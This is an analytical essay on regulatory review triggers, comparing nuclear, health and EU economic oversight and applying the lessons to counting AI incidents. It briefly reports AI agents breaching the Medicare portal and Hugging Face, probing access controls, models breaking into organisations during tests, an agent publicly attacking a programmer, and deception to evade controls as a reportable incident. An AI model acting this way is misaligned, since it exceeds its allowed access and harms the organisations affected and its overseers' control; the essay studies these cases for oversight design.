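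Germany relied on a late indicator during the pandemic. In November 2021 its federal and state governments tied COVID-19 restrictions to the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital over seven days, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 inhabitants. Officials filed each admission under the date the infection was registered, not the date of admission, so a figure could take weeks or months to settle.

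*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested eight ways of correcting recent counts that were too low because reports arrived late. Independent teams produced estimates every day from November 2021 to April 2022, before anyone knew the final figures. The methods removed much of the bias, but most estimates were still slightly too low because the teams underestimated how many reports would arrive very late. Almost all the methods also gave ranges that were too narrow, so the final figure fell outside them more often than it should have. For the most recent days, an average of the teams' estimates performed best.

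These were experienced modellers with a large daily supply of data, so a regulator with a dozen AI reports should probably treat 24 to 40 as too narrow as well. It would also have trouble estimating the share of incidents reported within a month, which it needs to divide by. Nowcasting relies on past delays being a good guide to present ones, and AI developers have only recently begun to search their old records. OpenAI is reviewing its agent testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Any incidents it finds will be added to months that seemed complete and will make the usual delay look longer. Better monitoring would shorten the delay. If the share reported within a month rose from 40% to 60% and the regulator did not notice, it would estimate 30 incidents from its dozen reports when the right answer was 20.

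A count of zero is even harder to correct, because zero divided by any share is still zero. No public report of the Medicare breach, the Gemini breaches or the earliest Claude breach appeared within a month of the event. The regulator can at least estimate how many incidents could have occurred despite a count of zero. If 40% of reports arrive in the first month and incidents occur independently, an average of 7.5 incidents a month would still produce no reports in the first month 5% of the time. Nowcasting also doesn't help with incidents that nobody ever reports, because it predicts the final number of reports, which may be well below the number of incidents.

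### When a published figure changes

Late reports raise a count towards its final value. Revisions are a separate problem because they can raise or lower a figure that seemed complete.

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Central banks use it to judge whether interest rates are too high or too low. *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) compared estimates of the US gap that economists could have made at the time with estimates that used later data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and the early estimates were especially poor around the turning points between boom and recession, when mistakes matter most. As with the credit-to-GDP gap, most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the series, not from corrections to the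 published data.

Errors of this size can change a decision. Orphanides showed in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) that the Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates, gives considerably different rates with the data available at the time than with revised data. The formula moves the interest rate by half a percentage point for every point of output gap. If economists first estimate the gap at −4% and later revise it to zero, the rate the formula originally gave was two percentage points too low.

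Nowcasting can't fix this, because there is no usual share to divide by and often no way to know the direction of the next revision. A regulator can still take three smaller steps. It can keep each dated version of the data, so that a later inquiry judges the reviewer on what was known at the time. It can test a proposed threshold on the figures as they first appeared, where the threshold will usually perform worse than on the final data. And it can decide in advance whether a revision may start a review of an old period. For AI incidents, a revision probably should start one if the model is still in use or the fault is still present.

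Accounts of a single incident change too. In an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarises the company's statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have honestly reported what it had found by 10 September, but a reviewer who had classed the incident as minor based on the email would have had to reopen it.

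### Acting before the data are complete

One remedy is a **provisional trigger**, which starts a review based on an estimate and ends it if the final figures fall below the threshold. The regulator with 12 reports would be using one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted a similar principle for incident reports at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, where he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

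The objection to starting a review on partial information is that people remember an alarm after it is withdrawn, as the CDC's stroke signal showed. Partial information also takes work to interpret. Australian officials had OpenAI's description of the breach from 10 September, but according to AP they were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. It makes sense to keep the first steps of a provisional review confidential and limited to gathering evidence, and to have the review lapse on a set date unless the reviewer renews it. Otherwise, a reviewer who has announced an investigation may be reluctant to admit that it was unnecessary.

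A **precursor indicator** measures something that tends to happen before the harm, such as an agent trying and failing to get past access controls. In the Medicare case, according to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to look at it urgently, though this is the company's own assessment. An alarm on the failed attempt might have prevented the one on the Medicare portal.

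Precursors are usually much more common than harm, so most of their alarms will be false, and their connection with harm can weaken without anyone noticing. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate flu in the United States about two weeks before the official figures were available. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that projecting older official figures forward was more accurate. Combining the two sources was more accurate still and roughly halved Google's average error, which suggests using a precursor alongside a late indicator instead of in place of it. For AI, the regulator would also depend on the developer for the data, since failed attempts seldom leave a trace that outsiders recognise.

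The third remedy is to treat **missing or overdue data as a trigger**. Under a similar IMF rule, a country needs a special waiver if the figures for a performance criterion are not available when an instalment falls due. The Board grants the waiver only if it believes the programme is on track and has no clear evidence that the criterion was missed. Without such a rule, a government that expected a bad number would benefit from publishing it late.

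This can't work with incident reports alone, because outsiders who don't know about an incident can't tell that a report is overdue. Developers would have to send a return on fixed dates even when they had nothing to report. Even that would not have exposed the Medicare breach in time, because in a return for April to June, due at the end of July, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. Its review had not yet found the breach. Developers would therefore need to report how much they had searched as well as what they had found. A report of no incidents in 141,006 runs, all of them reviewed, is useful, but the same report from a company that has reviewed nothing should lead to questions.

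The main objection is that lateness is poor evidence of danger. A small firm may miss the date because one employee is ill, while a large firm with something to hide can file an empty return on time. A strict deadline could also encourage companies to send in whatever they have and correct it later. The regulator should therefore respond to a late return with a phone call first, and demand records only if the data still do not arrive. It also has to notice missing data promptly, and checking an inbox once a day would not be enough.

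## What happens after a trigger is crossed

A regulator can pick a good indicator, set a sensible threshold and get its data on time, and the review may still come to nothing. Much depends on what the rule settles in advance:

- **Who opens the review.** If a crossing opens it automatically, nobody has to make an awkward decision. If an official has to open it, the official can also put it off.
- **The deadline**, for starting as well as for finishing.
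- **Access to evidence.** A reviewer with no right to see records or enter the building has to work with whatever the party under review hands over.
- **Publication.** Outsiders can judge a decision to do nothing only if the reviewer publishes the reasons for it.
- **What happens if the review never ends.** Delay suits the party under review if it can carry on as before, but not if a hold stays in place.
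- **What permits a stronger response, and what closes the case.** If the rule is silent on this, a bad finding may lead only to another review, or the reviewer may close the case on a promise.

American nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization and the European Union have made these choices very differently.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants. In the 1990s it graded each reactor about once every two years and could put the worst on a watch list. Being on the list had few consequences, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. The Dresden plant in Illinois stayed on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

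In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which ties its response to the results. The NRC's *ROP Framework* sets out the steps:

1. Every quarter, the operator of each plant sends the NRC a set of performance indicators. Sixteen are public, including emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation and leakage of reactor coolant.
2. The NRC compares each indicator with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour. Green is the expected range, white is outside it, yellow means a small loss of safety margin and red a significant one.
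3. Inspectors, some of whom work at the plant permanently, check the operator's figures and look for problems that the indicators do not cover. They give each finding a colour too, according to how much it matters for safety.
4. The NRC enters all the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, which puts the plant in one of five columns. The column determines how the NRC responds.

The current manual, which the NRC (2026) issued in May, contains new criteria for the columns.

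| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or more white results | An extra inspection to check the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | A larger inspection, including the NRC's own assessment of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow results, or one red | A still larger inspection, and a decision by senior managers on further action |
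| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not run |

One white result obliges the NRC to inspect, so the lower columns are a review trigger in the strict sense. The NRC does not fine the operator for a white indicator and generally reserves fines for conduct such as deliberately misreporting data or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. If performance gets worse, the NRC can issue binding orders or suspend the plant's licence.

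Managers may depart from the matrix, but the NRC's annual letter to the operator must discuss any departure. The letter must also explain why a plant has spent three years or more in column 3, an explanation nobody had to give for Dresden. Plants in column 3 or worse normally get a public meeting within 16 weeks of the end of the assessment period. Few plants get that far. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in column 2 for 2025.

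### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. Engineers had not designed the lining to hold the pressure alone. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. Congress's auditor, GAO, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

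Davis-Besse had received only green results since the new process began. The indicator for coolant leakage turns white at half the legal limit, or 0.5 gallons a minute at this plant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, leakage from unidentified sources reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, before the indicator existed, and stayed below 0.5 afterwards. If the process had started a year earlier, the plant would have received a white result and an extra inspection.

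Lowering the threshold would not have reliably solved the problem. Tests had shown that even a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could let boric acid eat away about four inches of steel a year. The indicator measured total leakage accurately enough but gave little information about where the water was going.

Other evidence was available. Air monitors in the reactor building normally needed new filters once a month, but between 1998 and 2002 boric acid clogged them hundreds of times. The filters also contained rust. An official of FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, says that in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel lid. The inspector did not remember them and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant.

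Inspectors were supposed to catch what the indicators missed, but the green results probably helped convince them that there was nothing to find. GAO found that the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer and therefore inspected less and asked fewer questions. The new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Earlier reports had mentioned the leakage and the rust, but later ones did not because the leakage was within limits.

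The NRC had also closed an earlier case too easily. In 1999 it cited FirstEnergy for a violation after boric acid corroded parts of a valve, and FirstEnergy promised to improve its corrosion control programme. NRC inspectors judged the plans adequate but never checked whether the company had carried out all of them.

By late 2001 the NRC knew that nozzles were cracking at similar plants. It asked operators to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it was due to refuel. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no written guidance for such a decision and gave no rationale for it for more than a year. The NRC's own estimate of the risk, which GAO's consultants thought too low, was above the level it generally accepted. The Action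 Matrix did not help with the decision because it showed the plant as green.

Once the hole was known, the system worked as intended. According to a letter from the NRC (2002), FirstEnergy needed the agency's approval before it could restart. The hold lasted two years, until the NRC lifted it in March 2004 on condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years.

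### Looser rules in 2026

Three white results in the same area of performance used to put a plant in column 3. In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that white results would no longer add up this way. They also stopped counting white findings in the matrix when the operator itself had found the problem, though inspectors still check the repair.

Leaving out problems that operators find themselves is sensible because it gives them a reason to look, much as waiving penalties gives pilots a reason to report. The case for no longer adding up white results is less certain. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) argued that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated white results since 2015. But operators knew what a third white result would bring and may have worked hard to avoid one, so the lack of recent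 cases doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary.

In March the commissioners also cut routine inspections. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this reduces baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that plants perform better than in 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of staff time and find very little.

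One of the cuts affects the team inspections that regularly examine how well each operator finds and fixes its own problems. Under the NRC's second *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 25 March, these inspections take place every three years, with two fewer team members. At Davis-Besse, about two and a half years passed between inspections of this kind, and the task force thought a more timely one might have exposed the failure to trace the leak. The Commission rejected a three-year interval as recently as 2023. It has now asked staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by a target date of December 2028. It can restore inspections if safety declines, but fewer inspections will make a decline harder to see.

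### The International Health Regulations

Governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Annex 2 of the regulations contains the test for reporting. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new subtype of human flu always qualifies. For other events, officials answer four questions:

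1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Under the amended text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, it must do so within 24 hours of its assessment.

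This threshold does not depend on the number of cases. A health ministry with four unexplained cases of pneumonia and no laboratory result can still apply it, which makes it useful for new dangers. However, the government answers the questions about its own situation, and the fourth question concerns harm it could suffer by answering honestly.

After a notification, WHO's Director-General may convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts and, after hearing its advice, decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration comes with recommendations on matters such as border screening and travel, but WHO cannot enforce them. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Renewal can become routine. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than a decade later.

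Amendments that WHO's members adopted in 2024 came into force in September 2025, though the United States has rejected them. They add a higher level, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* adds that WHO should now share information about an outbreak even if the country concerned will not cooperate. Previously the regulations only allowed this. The amendments also create a committee to oversee implementation. In 2027, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, is due to review how the amendments are working.

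### Too late for Ebola, too soon for swine flu

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. Its Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, and the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency two days later, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic killed over 11,000. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Experienced staff had sent warnings, but WHO's leaders either did not receive them or were not persuaded by them.

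WHO knew about the outbreak for more than four months, so the data were not the main problem. No rule obliged anyone to convene the committee. The panel recommended an intermediate level of alert that would let WHO raise concern without declaring a full emergency. The 2024 amendments instead added a level above a full emergency, which would not have helped Guinea in the spring of 2014.

WHO faced the opposite complaint over H1N1 swine flu. Chan declared an emergency on 25 April 2009, the day the committee first met, and declared a pandemic in June. The illness was mild for most people, and governments bought a lot of vaccine they didn't use. Critics, including the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, accused WHO of exaggerating the danger under the influence of drug companies.

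A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's handling of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. It reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for making its system of pandemic phases needlessly complicated, failing to measure severity consistently, and keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret. Later research estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, far more than the 18,500 or so deaths that laboratories had confirmed.

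Most of the anger over swine flu was about the pandemic declaration in June rather than the emergency in April. WHO defined a pandemic by how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared one. Those governments had in effect attached an automatic and expensive consequence to an indicator that left out severity. Blaming the early review for that would be unfair.

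Convening WHO's emergency committee on time doesn't guarantee action. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* notes that critics also blamed WHO for a late response to COVID-19, partly because China was at first reluctant to report. The committee met on 22 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It supported a declaration on 30 January. An independent panel later called the following month lost because most governments waited to see what would happen.

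### The EU's unused stage

The EU's procedure for economic imbalances has a further stage after the scoreboard and the in-depth review. If a country's imbalances are excessive, the Council can open an excessive imbalance procedure, demand a corrective plan and, if the country uses the euro, eventually fine it. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure (MIP)* (2018), the Commission identified excessive imbalances 16 times between 2012 and 2016 but never proposed opening the procedure. It gave the auditors little evidence to explain why.

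The wording of the law made this easier. When the Commission finds excessive imbalances, it must inform the Council, which "may" then open the procedure. The Commission believes that it can also choose whether to recommend the procedure. The regulation allows only three verdicts: no imbalances, imbalances and excessive imbalances. But from 2013 the Commission kept an extra category for countries with excessive imbalances that would not face the procedure. The auditors could not find out where this practice came from, though it appeared to be a political decision.

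The auditors had no complaint about the staff's advice on how to classify each country, which was clear and consistent. The advice then went to the commissioners and their private offices, where the auditors saw no formal procedure for considering it or recording the discussion. Some of the people the auditors consulted thought that never using the stage had made it a weaker deterrent. Others thought that using it in doubtful cases would also damage its credibility. That concern is reasonable for any one country, but it doesn't adequately explain why the stage wasn't used in any of the 16 cases.

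The stage still appears to be unused in 2026. In July, the Council of the European Union took note of Romania's excessive imbalances and called for the rules to be applied in full, including this stage "where appropriate", but it announced no procedure against Romania. This may be because Romania does not use the euro, so the EU could not fine it under the procedure, and because it has been in a separate procedure for excessive government deficits since 2020.

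### When a review replaces action

A review can make everyone appear to be addressing a problem while it continues. The EU's record is the strongest support for this objection, followed closely by the NRC's old watch list. The table compares how the three regimes work now.

| | Nuclear plants | Disease outbreaks | EU imbalances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who opens the review** | The NRC, which must act on one white result | WHO's Director-General, by choice | The Commission, by choice |
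| **Deadline** | Quarterly assessments | 24 hours to notify, none to convene the committee | A yearly cycle |
| **Evidence** | Inspectors on site | Whatever the country supplies, plus outside reports | Official statistics and visits |
| **Publication** | Colours and letters, except on security | The declaration and the committee's advice | Reviews and verdicts, but not always reasons |
| **If nothing is resolved** | The plant stays in its column, and the NRC must explain a long stay | Recommendations lapse after three months | Another review next year |
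| **Stronger response** | Depends on the column, up to closing the plant | Recommendations only | Possible fines, if the Commission and Council both choose to proceed |

The EU already has two of the usual remedies for a weak review. Its cycle has fixed dates, and the Commission publishes its analysis, which the auditors and most of the people they consulted thought was good. Neither feature led to escalation. The NRC's process leads to escalation more reliably because the result determines the matrix column, which determines the response. An NRC manager who wants to do less has to justify departing from the matrix, while a European commissioner can just not start the next stage.

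Some of the difference comes from the bodies' powers rather than their design. The NRC has legal power over companies, while WHO and the Commission deal with governments, which fund them and choose their leaders. The EU's reviews may also have helped even though they led to no fines. Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden no longer had imbalances by 2026, and none of them had faced the final stage, although economic growth may have contributed more than the Commission did. The auditors found that countries had been slow to carry out the Commission's recommendations.

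A fixed deadline helps most if the rule also states what happens when it passes. The European Court of Auditors proposed a similar rule for findings, under which the Commission should recommend the procedure whenever it finds that imbalances are excessive. The Commission could still decline in specific circumstances, but it would have to explain why publicly.

**Mandatory publication** lets others check that defence, but an announcement can also do harm. During the Ebola outbreak, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans and other measures that WHO had not asked for, which hurt the affected countries. A reviewer who expects an announcement to do harm will want to be very sure before making one, which is another reason to keep the early steps confidential and publish the conclusion and the reasons on a fixed date.

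A **hold** changes who loses from delay. Before the hold in March 2002, FirstEnergy could keep selling electricity while discussions continued. Afterwards, each week of delay cost it money, which gave it a strong reason to satisfy the NRC. But the shutdown order that NRC staff drafted in 2001 would also have been a hold, and the agency decided not to issue it. An official who has to order a hold may hesitate, as with any other strong response. Imposing one automatically at every crossing removes that decision but also stops harmless plants.

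A middle option is to start the hold when the party under review misses a deadline for providing evidence. The regulator then doesn't have to prove danger, and the party can avoid the hold by cooperating. If the NRC had made its request for nozzle inspections binding in this way, Davis-Besse would have shut down on 31 December 2001, nearly seven weeks earlier than it did. That would have shortened the period of danger but not prevented the damage, because the acid had probably been corroding the reactor for several years.

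## AI incident counts as an indicator

AI incident counts are hard to interpret because laws and databases define an incident differently, and only the companies know how much people use the systems involved. American nuclear operators, by contrast, agree on what an emergency shutdown is and know how long each reactor has run, so they can report the number of shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation.

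### What the definitions cover

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred for an event to count.

| Definition | What counts | Must harm occur? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes (events that could cause harm are "hazards") | None |
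| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | No | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
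| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, but a serious breach is enough | As above, with 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

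The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Under SB 53, deception counts as an incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition.

The EU AI Act requires incident reports under two articles. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains that a provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission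 says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This suits a review trigger, because a developer can start an investigation without accepting blame.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI found its agent's Medicare breach.

The European Commission does not appear to have finalised its guidance on Article 73. It invited comments on a draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumes one system failing on one occasion. They cite pricing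 algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by reacting to each other although no single program had failed.

Whether a death counts as an AI incident can depend on the definition. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient dies, that is an incident under the OECD and AI Incident Database definitions. In the EU, whether it counts depends on whether the chatbot is a high-risk system or runs on one of the most capable models. In California, it probably does not count under SB 53, because nobody stole or lost control of the model and the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

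Breaches by AI agents are harder to classify. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers that attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Even people who share a definition can count incidents differently. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during one set of badly configured tests, which could count as one incident or three. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

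### How the public databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several systems for classifying incidents by cause or type of harm, but its editors have not applied any of them to every case. A reader can therefore count the incidents in a year but cannot reliably tell whether severe ones are increasing.

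Reports that developers send to regulators may never reach these databases. California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records act. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and, from 1 January 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, compared with 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). That is a rise of 55%. The paper adds that the OECD monitor shows a sharper increase since January 2025, though the paper calls neither source complete.

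Three things besides more dangerous AI could produce such a rise:

- **Press attention.** Without the Wall Street Journal's report on the Gemini breaches, the databases might have recorded nothing about them.
- **New reporting duties.** Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration come from manufacturers that the law obliges to report.
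- **Growing use.** If twice as many people use equally safe chatbots, the number of incidents should roughly double.

Requiring companies to report incidents can raise the incident count while making people safer. Wei and Heim describe a study of American states that required companies to report cybersecurity breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies took more care once they had to report. A regulator that counted only breach reports would have judged the policy a failure.

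The three influences multiply:

reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

The 55% rise in reported incidents between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show how much use, incidents per use, or the share of incidents reported each changed. Assuming the reported share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by 20%.

### When 40 reports become 60

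Suppose 200 AI incidents happen in each of two years. In the first year, people report 20% of them, or 40. In the second year, a new law and more press interest raise the reported share to 30%, or 60. Reports rise by half even though the number of incidents stays the same.

The opposite error, missing a real increase in incidents, is more dangerous. If incidents rise from 200 to 300 while the share reported falls from 20% to 10%, reports fall from 40 to 30. A trigger based on rising report counts would not fire, even though incidents had increased by half.

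Some incidents are never reported, so waiting for late reports will not complete the count. A regulator with two separate sources can estimate how many incidents are missing from the overlap between them. For example, if a public database has 40 incidents, developers have reported 50 to the regulator, and 10 are in both, the database contains 20% of the regulator's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were 40/0.2, or 200. If the database has 60 incidents the next year, developers again report 50, and 15 are in both, the share is 30% and the estimate is still 200.

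The total number of AI incidents can be estimated from the overlap between news reports and developers' reports, a method ecologists use to count fish. It assumes that an incident in one source is no more likely to be in the other, which is doubtful here. A dramatic incident is more likely both to make the news and to prompt a report from the developer, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither source could detect. Still, a change in the overlap would be a sign to the regulator that reporting had changed. In California only the state could do the matching, since the developers' reports are confidential.

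### What to divide by

Dividing incidents by the amount of use would remove the effect of growth, but AI has no obvious unit of use. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month and someone who talks to a chatbot all night. Conversations are a better measure for chatbots, but not for agents, which may work for hours on a single instruction. Unauthorised actions are better measured per hour of agent activity, and incidents involving a medical tool per patient.

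Developers hold most of this information and release it only occasionally. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, in which the user might lose independent judgement or control, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies measured different things in different units, so nobody can add the figures or use them to tell which product is safer.

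A rate can also hide an increase in harm. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the share in distress stayed at 0.07%, another 500,000 people would be affected. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether a product has become more dangerous, and the count to arrange help for the people affected.

### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents catch the cases they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as health and finance:

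1. **Causation.** AI must have been a cause of the incident.
2. **Scope.** Assessors drop incidents that existing rules exclude, such as military ones.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control is enough, even without confirmed harm.
4. **Pattern.** Assessors group incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period.
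5. **Harm.** The harm must belong to a recognised category and reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic).
6. **Spread.** Containing the incident requires cooperation between countries.
7. **Irreversibility.** Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss.** A narrowly avoided incident has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets the third criterion or involves severe harm that is spreading across borders. Lesser warning signs lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support. Anything else is a "discard", meaning it needs no international response. The team then worked through ten incidents and varied the details of each to see what would change the result.

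| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence used AI to write fake news | Escalate |
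| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
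| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. The image and psychological harm cases were harder. Gomez and colleagues say that both reached the required severity once assessors added up many small harms, as the fourth criterion allows. But they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's own descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The assessors therefore seem to have chosen "escalate" in both cases more because they thought the harm was plainly serious than because of the written rule.

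A case marked "discard" can still involve harm, as the school shooting did. It failed the first criterion because the AI had not caused the shooting. But OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so a national regulator could have good reason to review how the company handles such warnings.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every AI risk and that other assessors might judge them differently, so they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Even if all ten results were right and the incidents were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 26% (at the 95% confidence level). The team chose the incidents to cover particular dangers, so the sample was not random. It contains few if any routine incidents and therefore provides little evidence of how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The test is better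 evidence about which rules are hard to apply than about how accurate they are.

### Four ways to miss an incident

The difficult cases led Gomez and colleagues to four weaknesses in existing laws.

Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 usually require incident reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights, but any injury will probably happen elsewhere and much later. SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft until somebody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. The Code of Practice already does this in part with its five-day reporting rule for cybersecurity breaches.

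The laws also assess incidents one at a time. One fake image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them are a much larger problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause, but no AI law has an equivalent rule.

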